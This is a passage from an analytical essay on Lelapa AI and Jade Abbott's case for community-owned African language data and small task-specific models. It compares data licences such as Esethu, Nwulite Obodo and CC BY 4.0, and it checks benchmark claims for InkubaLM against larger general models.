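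All the proceeds go to one of the contracting organisations, referred to as "Party A" in the published extracts. It is probably the data partner, since Rajab and colleagues assign that partner to collect and allocate fees. Lelapa's collaborators on the scheme included Way With Words, a transcription and speech data company. If Party A is a company that makes datasets, the fees will pay for its own services.

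The contract offers real protection by preventing anyone from keeping the money for themselves. New recordings would also create paid work for isiXhosa speakers, though not necessarily for the original eight. But a community that owned its data would presumably have some say over the price and the buyers. A diagram in the paper shows community representatives ensuring that benefits are distributed fairly, but it doesn't show who chooses them or what they can veto.

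The law makes this hard to fix. *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* explains that the person who makes a recording, rather than the speaker, normally owns the copyright initially. Any rights for the community have to come from a contract.

### Data without a suitable licence

Abbott had earlier co-written *Participatory Translations of Oshiwambo* (Nekoto, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2022), which describes more than 5,000 sentences that Namibians wrote in the Oshindonga dialect and translated into English, partly to pass cultural knowledge between generations. The team never released the sentences because, according to Rajab and colleagues, no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who had made them. As a result, foreign companies couldn't exploit the data, but Namibian engineers couldn't use it either.

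Most of Masakhane's early models were built on JW300, a collection of texts owned by the Jehovah's Witnesses. In *JW300*, Agić and Vulić gave its licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", but the website they had copied the texts from prohibited text and data mining. Masakhane's organisers asked for permission and the Jehovah's Witnesses refused, according to the case study *Masakhane: Use of the JW300 Dataset for Natural Language Processing*. The case study says the prohibition was discovered in a legal audit in 2023, though *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022) had already reported that JW300 was unavailable for lack of permission. Masakhane stopped using JW300 and turned towards data made by its own community.

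The episode doesn't fit the mining comparison well, because here African volunteers used text without its owner's consent. They weren't selling a product back to anyone, which is the part of extraction that Abbott objects to most. But the Jehovah's Witnesses wanted a say in how others use their words, which Abbott also wants for African speakers.

Other groups have written licences to give communities a say in how their data is used. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, developed by African lawyers and researchers, fees depend on whether the user is in a developing country. The Kaitiakitanga licences, from New Zealand, let Māori custodians refuse any use. The table compares these licences with Esethu and with CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires little more than credit.

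| Licence | Research | Commercial use | Where fees go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY 4.0 | Free | Free | No fees |
| Nwulite Obodo | Free in developing countries, fee elsewhere | Free in developing countries, royalty elsewhere | Can fund local data, but this is optional |
| Esethu | Free | Free for African entities, fee for others | Must fund more African language data |
| Kaitiakitanga | Only with permission | Only with permission | Negotiated case by case |

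A startup in India would pay under Esethu, but a university in Britain would not. Under Nwulite Obodo, the reverse is true. Only the Māori approach is strong enough for a community that wants to keep prayers or songs out of commercial products entirely.

### The case for open data

Most of the largest new African speech datasets use CC BY 4.0 instead. One reason is that researchers need to build on each other's work. According to African Business' *Not lost in translation*, Anri Lombard, who helped build a language model for South Africa's 11 official written languages at the University of Cape Town, told UCT News that much of the team's progress depended on earlier open research. Special licences hinder this even when they allow free use for research, because some have conflicting conditions and nobody can legally merge the datasets they cover.

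Open licences are also much easier to enforce, because nobody has to decide who counts as African or investigate shareholders. To collect a fee under Esethu, the licensor would first have to discover that a company had trained on its recordings, and a finished model contains no list of them. Abbott told her London audience that some companies scrape data they aren't supposed to use and have lawyers to defend the practice, and that she didn't know how to fight them. These companies may therefore avoid the fees that honest companies pay under a restrictive licence.

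Abbott's side replies that equal access favours the best equipped, a worry Birhane and colleagues raised about Masakhane. Rajab and colleagues add that open licences treat all users as if they had similar money and computing power.

Both sides can cite African Next Voices. The project, with $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation, released 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in late 2025. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the South African part, which includes 504 hours of isiXhosa from 485 speakers. That is 50 times as much as the Esethu dataset, and it was funded by grants and a gift from Meta, with no licence fees. Some of the same people worked on both datasets. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa and co-wrote the Esethu paper, and staff of Way With Words helped write both papers.

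When Marivate and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 hours of isiXhosa speech, its word error rate was 39.6%. The rate fell to 26.1% with 150 hours and 24.2% with 250. The 10-hour study used a different model and test, so its 31.0% isn't comparable. At the rate Esethu's stated inputs allow, a 10-hour dataset would take many years to reach even 50 hours.

Large companies have also benefited, as Rajab and colleagues would expect. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) lists African Next Voices among the partner-made data for Meta's speech recognition system, which covers more than 1,600 languages. Meta made the system open-source, so African developers and speakers can use it too, but it is also a free competitor to companies like Lelapa. Abbott tends to argue as if African speakers and African companies had the same interests, but here their interests differ. The Esethu fee protects the companies more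 directly than it helps the speakers.

Marivate and colleagues admit to mixed feelings about their choice, writing that standard open licences can undermine community ownership and praising both Esethu and Nwulite Obodo. They attached a statement restricting uses such as voice cloning. The Kenyan team added a request form and a ban on surveillance. Since CC BY 4.0 permits any use, including commercial use, it is doubtful how far either team could enforce these conditions.

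African universities and companies led the collection of WAXAL, a speech dataset that Google released in February 2026, and Google says they keep full ownership of what they collected. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset began with 21 languages and has grown to 27, with over 14,100 hours of speech. Outside researchers soon used it for speech recognition models in 19 of the languages, and unpaid native speakers helped check the models, according to *WaxalNet* (2026).

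Diack and colleagues give the licence as CC BY 4.0, but the dataset's Hugging Face page has contradicted the claim that this covers the whole collection. Where it does apply, the partners who own the recordings can expect credit and can also offer them on other terms, but they can't charge Google or anyone else for a use the licence already allows. The owners are the institutions that ran the project, not the more than 5,000 people who recorded spoken descriptions of pictures.

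## Small models built for a stated use

Abbott would rather start with a model that solves one real problem. Many AI companies are instead aiming for artificial general intelligence, software that could do almost any mental work. Her response to that phrase is "General for whom?", and in InfoQ's *How to Build Effective LLMs* she said the answer often leaves out the majority world.

Abbott objects that large general models reproduce the outlook of English speakers, that companies build them for languages whose speakers have money, and that their environmental harm falls partly on people who gain little from them.

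### The outlook of English speakers

Abbott, who describes AI as an averaging machine, said at QCon London that it keeps representing the majority's view even after developers adjust it. To show that languages carry different ways of thinking, she cited three South African expressions. "Now" means now, "now-now" means in perhaps 5 to 15 minutes, and "just now" can mean up to four hours away. Because all three are English, the example suggests that outlooks vary between places as well as between languages, and a model could learn these meanings from South African English.

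Abbott gave no measurement of a model's outlook. Some evidence shows that large models contain a good deal of knowledge about Africa. In *AfrIFact* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 98 out of 100 when checking claims about culture and news in English, even without supporting evidence, but it scored lower in every African language. But knowing facts about a culture is different from sharing its outlook. Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Lugha-Llama* that a common test of knowledge in African languages was translated from English, and that some of its subjects favour Western and American knowledge.

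Small African models also rely on dominant languages. In *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) trained a model for South Africa's 11 official written languages on text that was 84% Afrikaans and English. When they tried a more balanced mixture, the model did worse.

### Linguistic justice

Abbott uses the term "linguistic justice" when she objects that whether a language's speakers get tools depends on how many there are and how wealthy they are. She doesn't say exactly what a just distribution would be. She also argues, on practical grounds, that AI can't improve schooling or health care for people it can't communicate with. Countries without a common language also trade less with each other.

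*Where Are We?* (2025), which introduced a set of African-language tests called Sahara, links poor model performance to government language policies that left many languages with little data. Abbott's explanation can also be true, because policy affects how much text exists and the market affects whether a company pays for more. But it means companies are only partly to blame. Some companies also support far more languages than are profitable. Meta, for example, built speech recognition for more than 1,600.

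### Electricity, water and minerals

Abbott put the water use of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, at half a litre for every 10 to 50 queries, or 10 to 50 millilitres a query, and told her audience that the figure was old. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.26 millilitres of water and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about what a 10-watt bulb uses in a minute and a half. The water figure is roughly 40 to 190 times lower than Abbott's, but it leaves out training and the water that power stations use. Long tasks also use far more than a typical prompt.

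The electricity needed to answer a single question is therefore a weak argument against large models now. Abbott's concern about training is stronger, because companies seldom report the training runs that crash or produce a useless model. She compared the electricity used to train GPT-3 with what homes use in Johannesburg, where scheduled power cuts can last four hours. The comparison shows how much electricity training took, but OpenAI didn't take it from Johannesburg.

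Mining is the clearest case of technology harming people who gain little from it. Abbott points to the Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups fight over minerals used in chips. Phones use these minerals too, and she didn't estimate AI's share.

She wants developers to publish each model's emissions in its model card, a short document that describes what the model is for and how they made it. *InkubaLM* (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024), a paper Abbott co-wrote about Lelapa's small language model, reported 53.76 kg of carbon dioxide for training on eight chips over 16 days. The true total was probably about eight times higher, near 430 kg, which is still very little for training a language model. The reported figure works out to exactly 0.14 kg an hour over 384 hours, which is about right for one such chip in Singapore, where the computers were, but not for eight.

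### Choosing a model for the job

In Abbott's alternative, the team first writes down what the software has to do, who will use it, what hardware it will run on and how quickly it must respond. She told TechCentral that Lelapa builds models as an engineer builds a bridge, knowing the tolerances in advance. Sometimes the best solution needs no AI. The hardware may be a phone with no connection, since by her figures 43% of Africa lacks consistent electricity, while mobile phones are common.

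Next, the team looks for the smallest existing model likely to work, preferably one trained on a related language. Lelapa once fine-tuned a small Swahili-based model and a much larger English one for the same tasks, and Abbott said the Swahili one did far better, though she gave no scores. The team tests the model it picks, reads the mistakes, and then decides whether to train it further, pay people to create more data, or try another model. Lelapa has about ten models and switches between them.

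A technique called LoRA reduces the computing power needed for fine-tuning. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables. A table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns contains about 4.2 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA leaves the table unchanged and trains two smaller ones, say 2,048 by 8 and 8 by 2,048. Multiplying these two gives a correction for the whole table, but together they contain only 32,768 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original.

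### Distillation and quantization

Distillation trains a small "student" model by adjusting its parameters until its next-word probabilities are close to those of a large "teacher". Suppose a sentence begins "She took the baby to the" and the next word is "clinic". Ordinary training shows the student only that word. A teacher might give "clinic" a probability of 60%, "hospital" 39% and "banana" almost nothing, so the student also learns that "hospital" would have been nearly right.

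The student model can learn more from each example this way, but it also picks up the teacher model's mistakes. It can't learn Dendi from a teacher that hasn't learned the language. The small amount of energy used to train the student also doesn't include what another company already used to train the teacher.

Quantization stores each parameter less precisely. Engineers replace a 32-bit number x with an 8-bit whole number q, using a scale s that many parameters share:

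q = round(x / s), and the model then uses s × q in place of x

If the largest parameter is 1, s can be 1/127. A parameter of 0.3 is then stored as 38, which converts back to 0.2992. Quantizing this way would shrink InkubaLM's 422 million parameters from about 1.7 gigabytes to 0.4. Most rounding errors do little harm, but Abbott tells engineers to recheck the model's performance before releasing it.

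### A test set for every complaint

Years ago a client told Abbott that a language model had a bug, meaning that it worked badly for one kind of use. One test can show that an ordinary bug is gone, but getting one sentence right proves much less about a model. Abbott's team therefore turned each complaint into a small set of similar examples and recorded the percentage the model got right. They tested every later model they considered releasing on all of these sets.

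Suppose a bank complains that the software mishears account numbers when isiZulu speakers switch to English for the digits. The team collects 50 examples, and a new model raises the score on them from 60% to 90%. If the next model drops to 70%, the team reopens the complaint, even if that model is better on average.

This method gives clients a clearer answer than one overall score. But with 50 examples and a true success rate of 80%, chance alone often moves the result by five or six percentage points. People who can't use the software at all may never complain, so their problems may never be turned into tests.

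### What a few thousand translations can do

Abbott cites the 2022 news translation study she co-wrote with Adelani and colleagues as evidence that small datasets can be enough. She told her London audience that a small number of carefully chosen sentences could improve results if the model was also smaller, to suit the data.

The study supports her claims about data better than her claims about size, since large pre-trained models did best. But models that were large in 2022 are small by today's standards, so the finding still counts against automatically choosing the biggest. The study doesn't show that a few thousand translations are enough to build a model from scratch.

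### Training InkubaLM

Lelapa did build a small model from nothing. InkubaLM, named after the isiZulu word for dung beetle, has 0.4 billion parameters. Tonja and colleagues trained it on 2.4 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa and isiZulu, with some English and French. About half of the tokens were Swahili. (The paper lists 759.5 million tokens for Yoruba, which would mean 345 per sentence. The decimal point is probably in the wrong place, because 76 million would make the totals add up.)

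Tonja and colleagues compared InkubaLM with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning any of them for the tests. They scored translation with BLEU and the other tasks with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false answers.

| Test | InkubaLM | Best of the other six | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | 30.9 | 34.9 | about 33 |
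| Translation from English | 8.2 | 9.8 | – |
| Translation into English | 6.8 | 17.1 | – |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 26.2 | 30.3 | about 25 |
| Inference | 33.5 | 41.5 | about 33 |

The paper's abstract emphasises that InkubaLM beat many larger models at sentiment analysis. It beat five of the six other models on average, but only because it scored 42.5 in Swahili. Its average for Hausa and Yoruba was the lowest of the seven. Lelapa AI's launch announcement, *InkubaLM*, also claimed that the model beat the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 at inference, but the paper's scores are 33.5 for InkubaLM and 37.7 for LLaMA 3. Lombard and colleagues later repeated a version of this mistake.

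### Independent tests of InkubaLM

In 2025, Buzaaba and colleagues compared InkubaLM with their own model, Lugha-Llama. In the inference test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would get 33.3% right. InkubaLM averaged 32.9% with instructions in English and 33.7% with instructions in each test language.

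These averages cover 16 African languages, but InkubaLM was trained on only five of them. Counting only those five raises the averages to 33.6% and 33.9%, still no better than guessing. On a question-answering test, InkubaLM scored 1.7, while Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 20.1. Another 8-billion-parameter model scored only 2.0, so the test may partly measure whether a model answers in the expected form.

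Lelapa defends InkubaLM as a base model, meant to be fine-tuned before use, which is a fair reason not to dismiss it over these scores. But Tonja and colleagues also chose to test it without fine-tuning, and their results don't support the claim that it performs comparably to much larger models on inference.

In 2025 Lelapa and Zindi, which runs data science contests, invited people to make InkubaLM smaller. More than 490 took part, according to Lelapa AI's *Africa's First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller*. Stefan Strydom's second-placed entry had only 40 million parameters, a cut of about 90%. Strydom trimmed the vocabulary, removed layers and used one table for both reading and writing tokens. The vocabulary was a good place to cut because InkubaLM has 2,048 numbers for each of 61,788 tokens, and two such tables would account for about 60% of its parameters.

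Lelapa announced that the contest had shrunk InkubaLM by up to 75% "without sacrificing performance" but published no scores with the announcement. InkubaLM did little better than chance on several tests, so maintaining its performance would not have been very difficult.

### Better evidence for small models

Lombard and colleagues provide better evidence for Abbott's approach, though most of it comes from other people's models. Their own model, MzansiLM, has 125 million parameters. They compared models on sorting isiXhosa news by topic and on recognising which of 40 requests a user is making, a task close to call-centre work. The topic scores are F1 and the request scores are percentages.

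| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned for the task | News topics | User requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM | 0.4 billion | No | 7.4 | 0.3 |
| MzansiLM | 0.125 billion | Yes | 78.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | No | 68.4 | 34.3 |
| AfriBERTa | 0.126 billion | Yes | 87.0 | 94.4 |
| AfroXLMR-large | 0.55 billion | Yes | 97.3 | 96.9 |

AfroXLMR-large beat a model more than 100 times its size on both tasks. AfriBERTa, trained from scratch on African languages, also beat the larger model. Fine-tuning gave the small models an advantage, but preparing a model for its task is what Abbott recommends.

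However, small size alone wasn't enough for good results. MzansiLM is about as large as AfriBERTa, yet it failed completely at recognising requests. AfriBERTa and AfroXLMR read a whole text at once and choose a label, while MzansiLM, InkubaLM and Llama write an answer one token at a time. Lombard and colleagues conclude that models like AfriBERTa and AfroXLMR are still the better choice for classification.

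They also reused text from InkubaLM's training data. After removing duplicates and poor-quality passages, they kept only 27% of the words. Abbott's argument depends on a small dataset being good, and much of this text was apparently duplicated or poor.

### Large models have improved

Large general models may become good enough at African languages to make specialised ones unnecessary. The general model GPT-3.5 was easy to beat in February 2023, when Abbott and two colleagues compared it with Africa-centred models on the Lelapa AI blog.

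UBC NLP, a research group at the University of British Columbia, publishes average scores on the Sahara benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored 36.0, GPT-5 50.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 55.7. GPT-5.1 scored 48.3, lower than the older GPT-5. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 21.1. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that even the older Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic in Swahili, isiZulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English, but that translation into African languages was harder.

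*AfrIFact* reports GPT-5.2's results by language, including some languages that technology companies serve poorly. The model judged claims with and without supporting evidence. The study reports two scores for each test, and the table shows the range.

| Language | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98–99 | 98 |
| Amharic | 89–90 | 83–84 |
| Hausa | 86 | 82–83 |
| Igbo | 84–87 | 85–86 |
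| Shona | 83–85 | 74 |
| Yoruba | 83–86 | 81 |
| isiZulu | 82–84 | 69 |
| Oromo | 80–82 | 87–88 |
| Wolof | 79–80 | 70–71 |
| Twi | 78–81 | 90–92 |
| Swahili | 71–73 | 71–72 |

The gap with English is large, but it doesn't follow the amount of text in each language. Swahili has far more text than Twi but scored lower, perhaps because its claims were harder. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may well do better.

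Some models adapted to African languages did worse than general ones. In *AfrIFact*, the 12-billion-parameter AfriqueGemma averaged 35 to 39 with evidence, while Google's Gemma 3 of the same size averaged 52 to 57. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) also found that Africa-centred models made worse language tutors than the models they were based on. The paper suggests that their training didn't suit the task of teaching African languages to English speakers. If so, the result supports Abbott's emphasis on the task, but not the assumption that an African model will do better at any African-language job.

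### Reasons to keep small models

Pelonomi Moiloa, Lelapa's chief executive, told Mzekandaba in September 2026 that competing models had got better at certain local languages where developers had enough data, and that the value lay less in the models than in where people use them. She also said that Lelapa's translation models had needed 60% less data and 60% less computing than adapting a model to a language normally takes. She named no baseline and gave no translation scores, so readers cannot check the claim or tell whether the translations are as good as those from models that use more data.

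*How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) gives Lelapa's fuller reply, that specialised models can still beat general ones at specific tasks. The post relies on *AfroBench* (2023), a later version of which tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. The science translation study by Abdulmumin and colleagues offers more recent support, since a small fine-tuned model nearly matched GPT-5.4 on single sentences. A company translating short messages might accept slightly worse results to run a cheaper model on its own computers.

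Small models can also work without an internet connection. InkubaLM runs on a laptop, while Buzaaba and colleagues say that their 8-billion-parameter model is too demanding for most consumer hardware. A bank that runs a model itself can keep its customers' calls private. Lelapa's customers don't automatically get these benefits, because the company offers Vulavula as an online service that other software connects to. Abbott hopes to use federated learning, in which phones improve a model locally and send back changes to its parameters instead of users' data. She told InfoQ that Lelapa wasn't doing this yet.

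Speech gives specialists a better opportunity, since callers mix languages and talk over background noise. *AfriVox* (2026) found that speech models performed poorly on unscripted speech and that their quality varied widely even among African languages they officially supported. Fine-tuning an open model for three Nigerian languages cut its word error rate by up to 54%. Large companies can fine-tune models too, so Lelapa's advantage depends on having recordings those companies lack.

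Abbott's last reply is that general models still leave out most of Africa's languages. Small models also leave out most of them. Lelapa chose InkubaLM's five languages because they had many speakers and available text, which also makes those languages attractive to large companies. MzansiLM covers more neglected languages, but it was trained on only about 819,000 tokens of isiNdebele, compared with 2.5 billion of Afrikaans. About a million South Africans speak isiNdebele at home, but Lombard and colleagues left it out of their main tests because suitable tests were too scattered.
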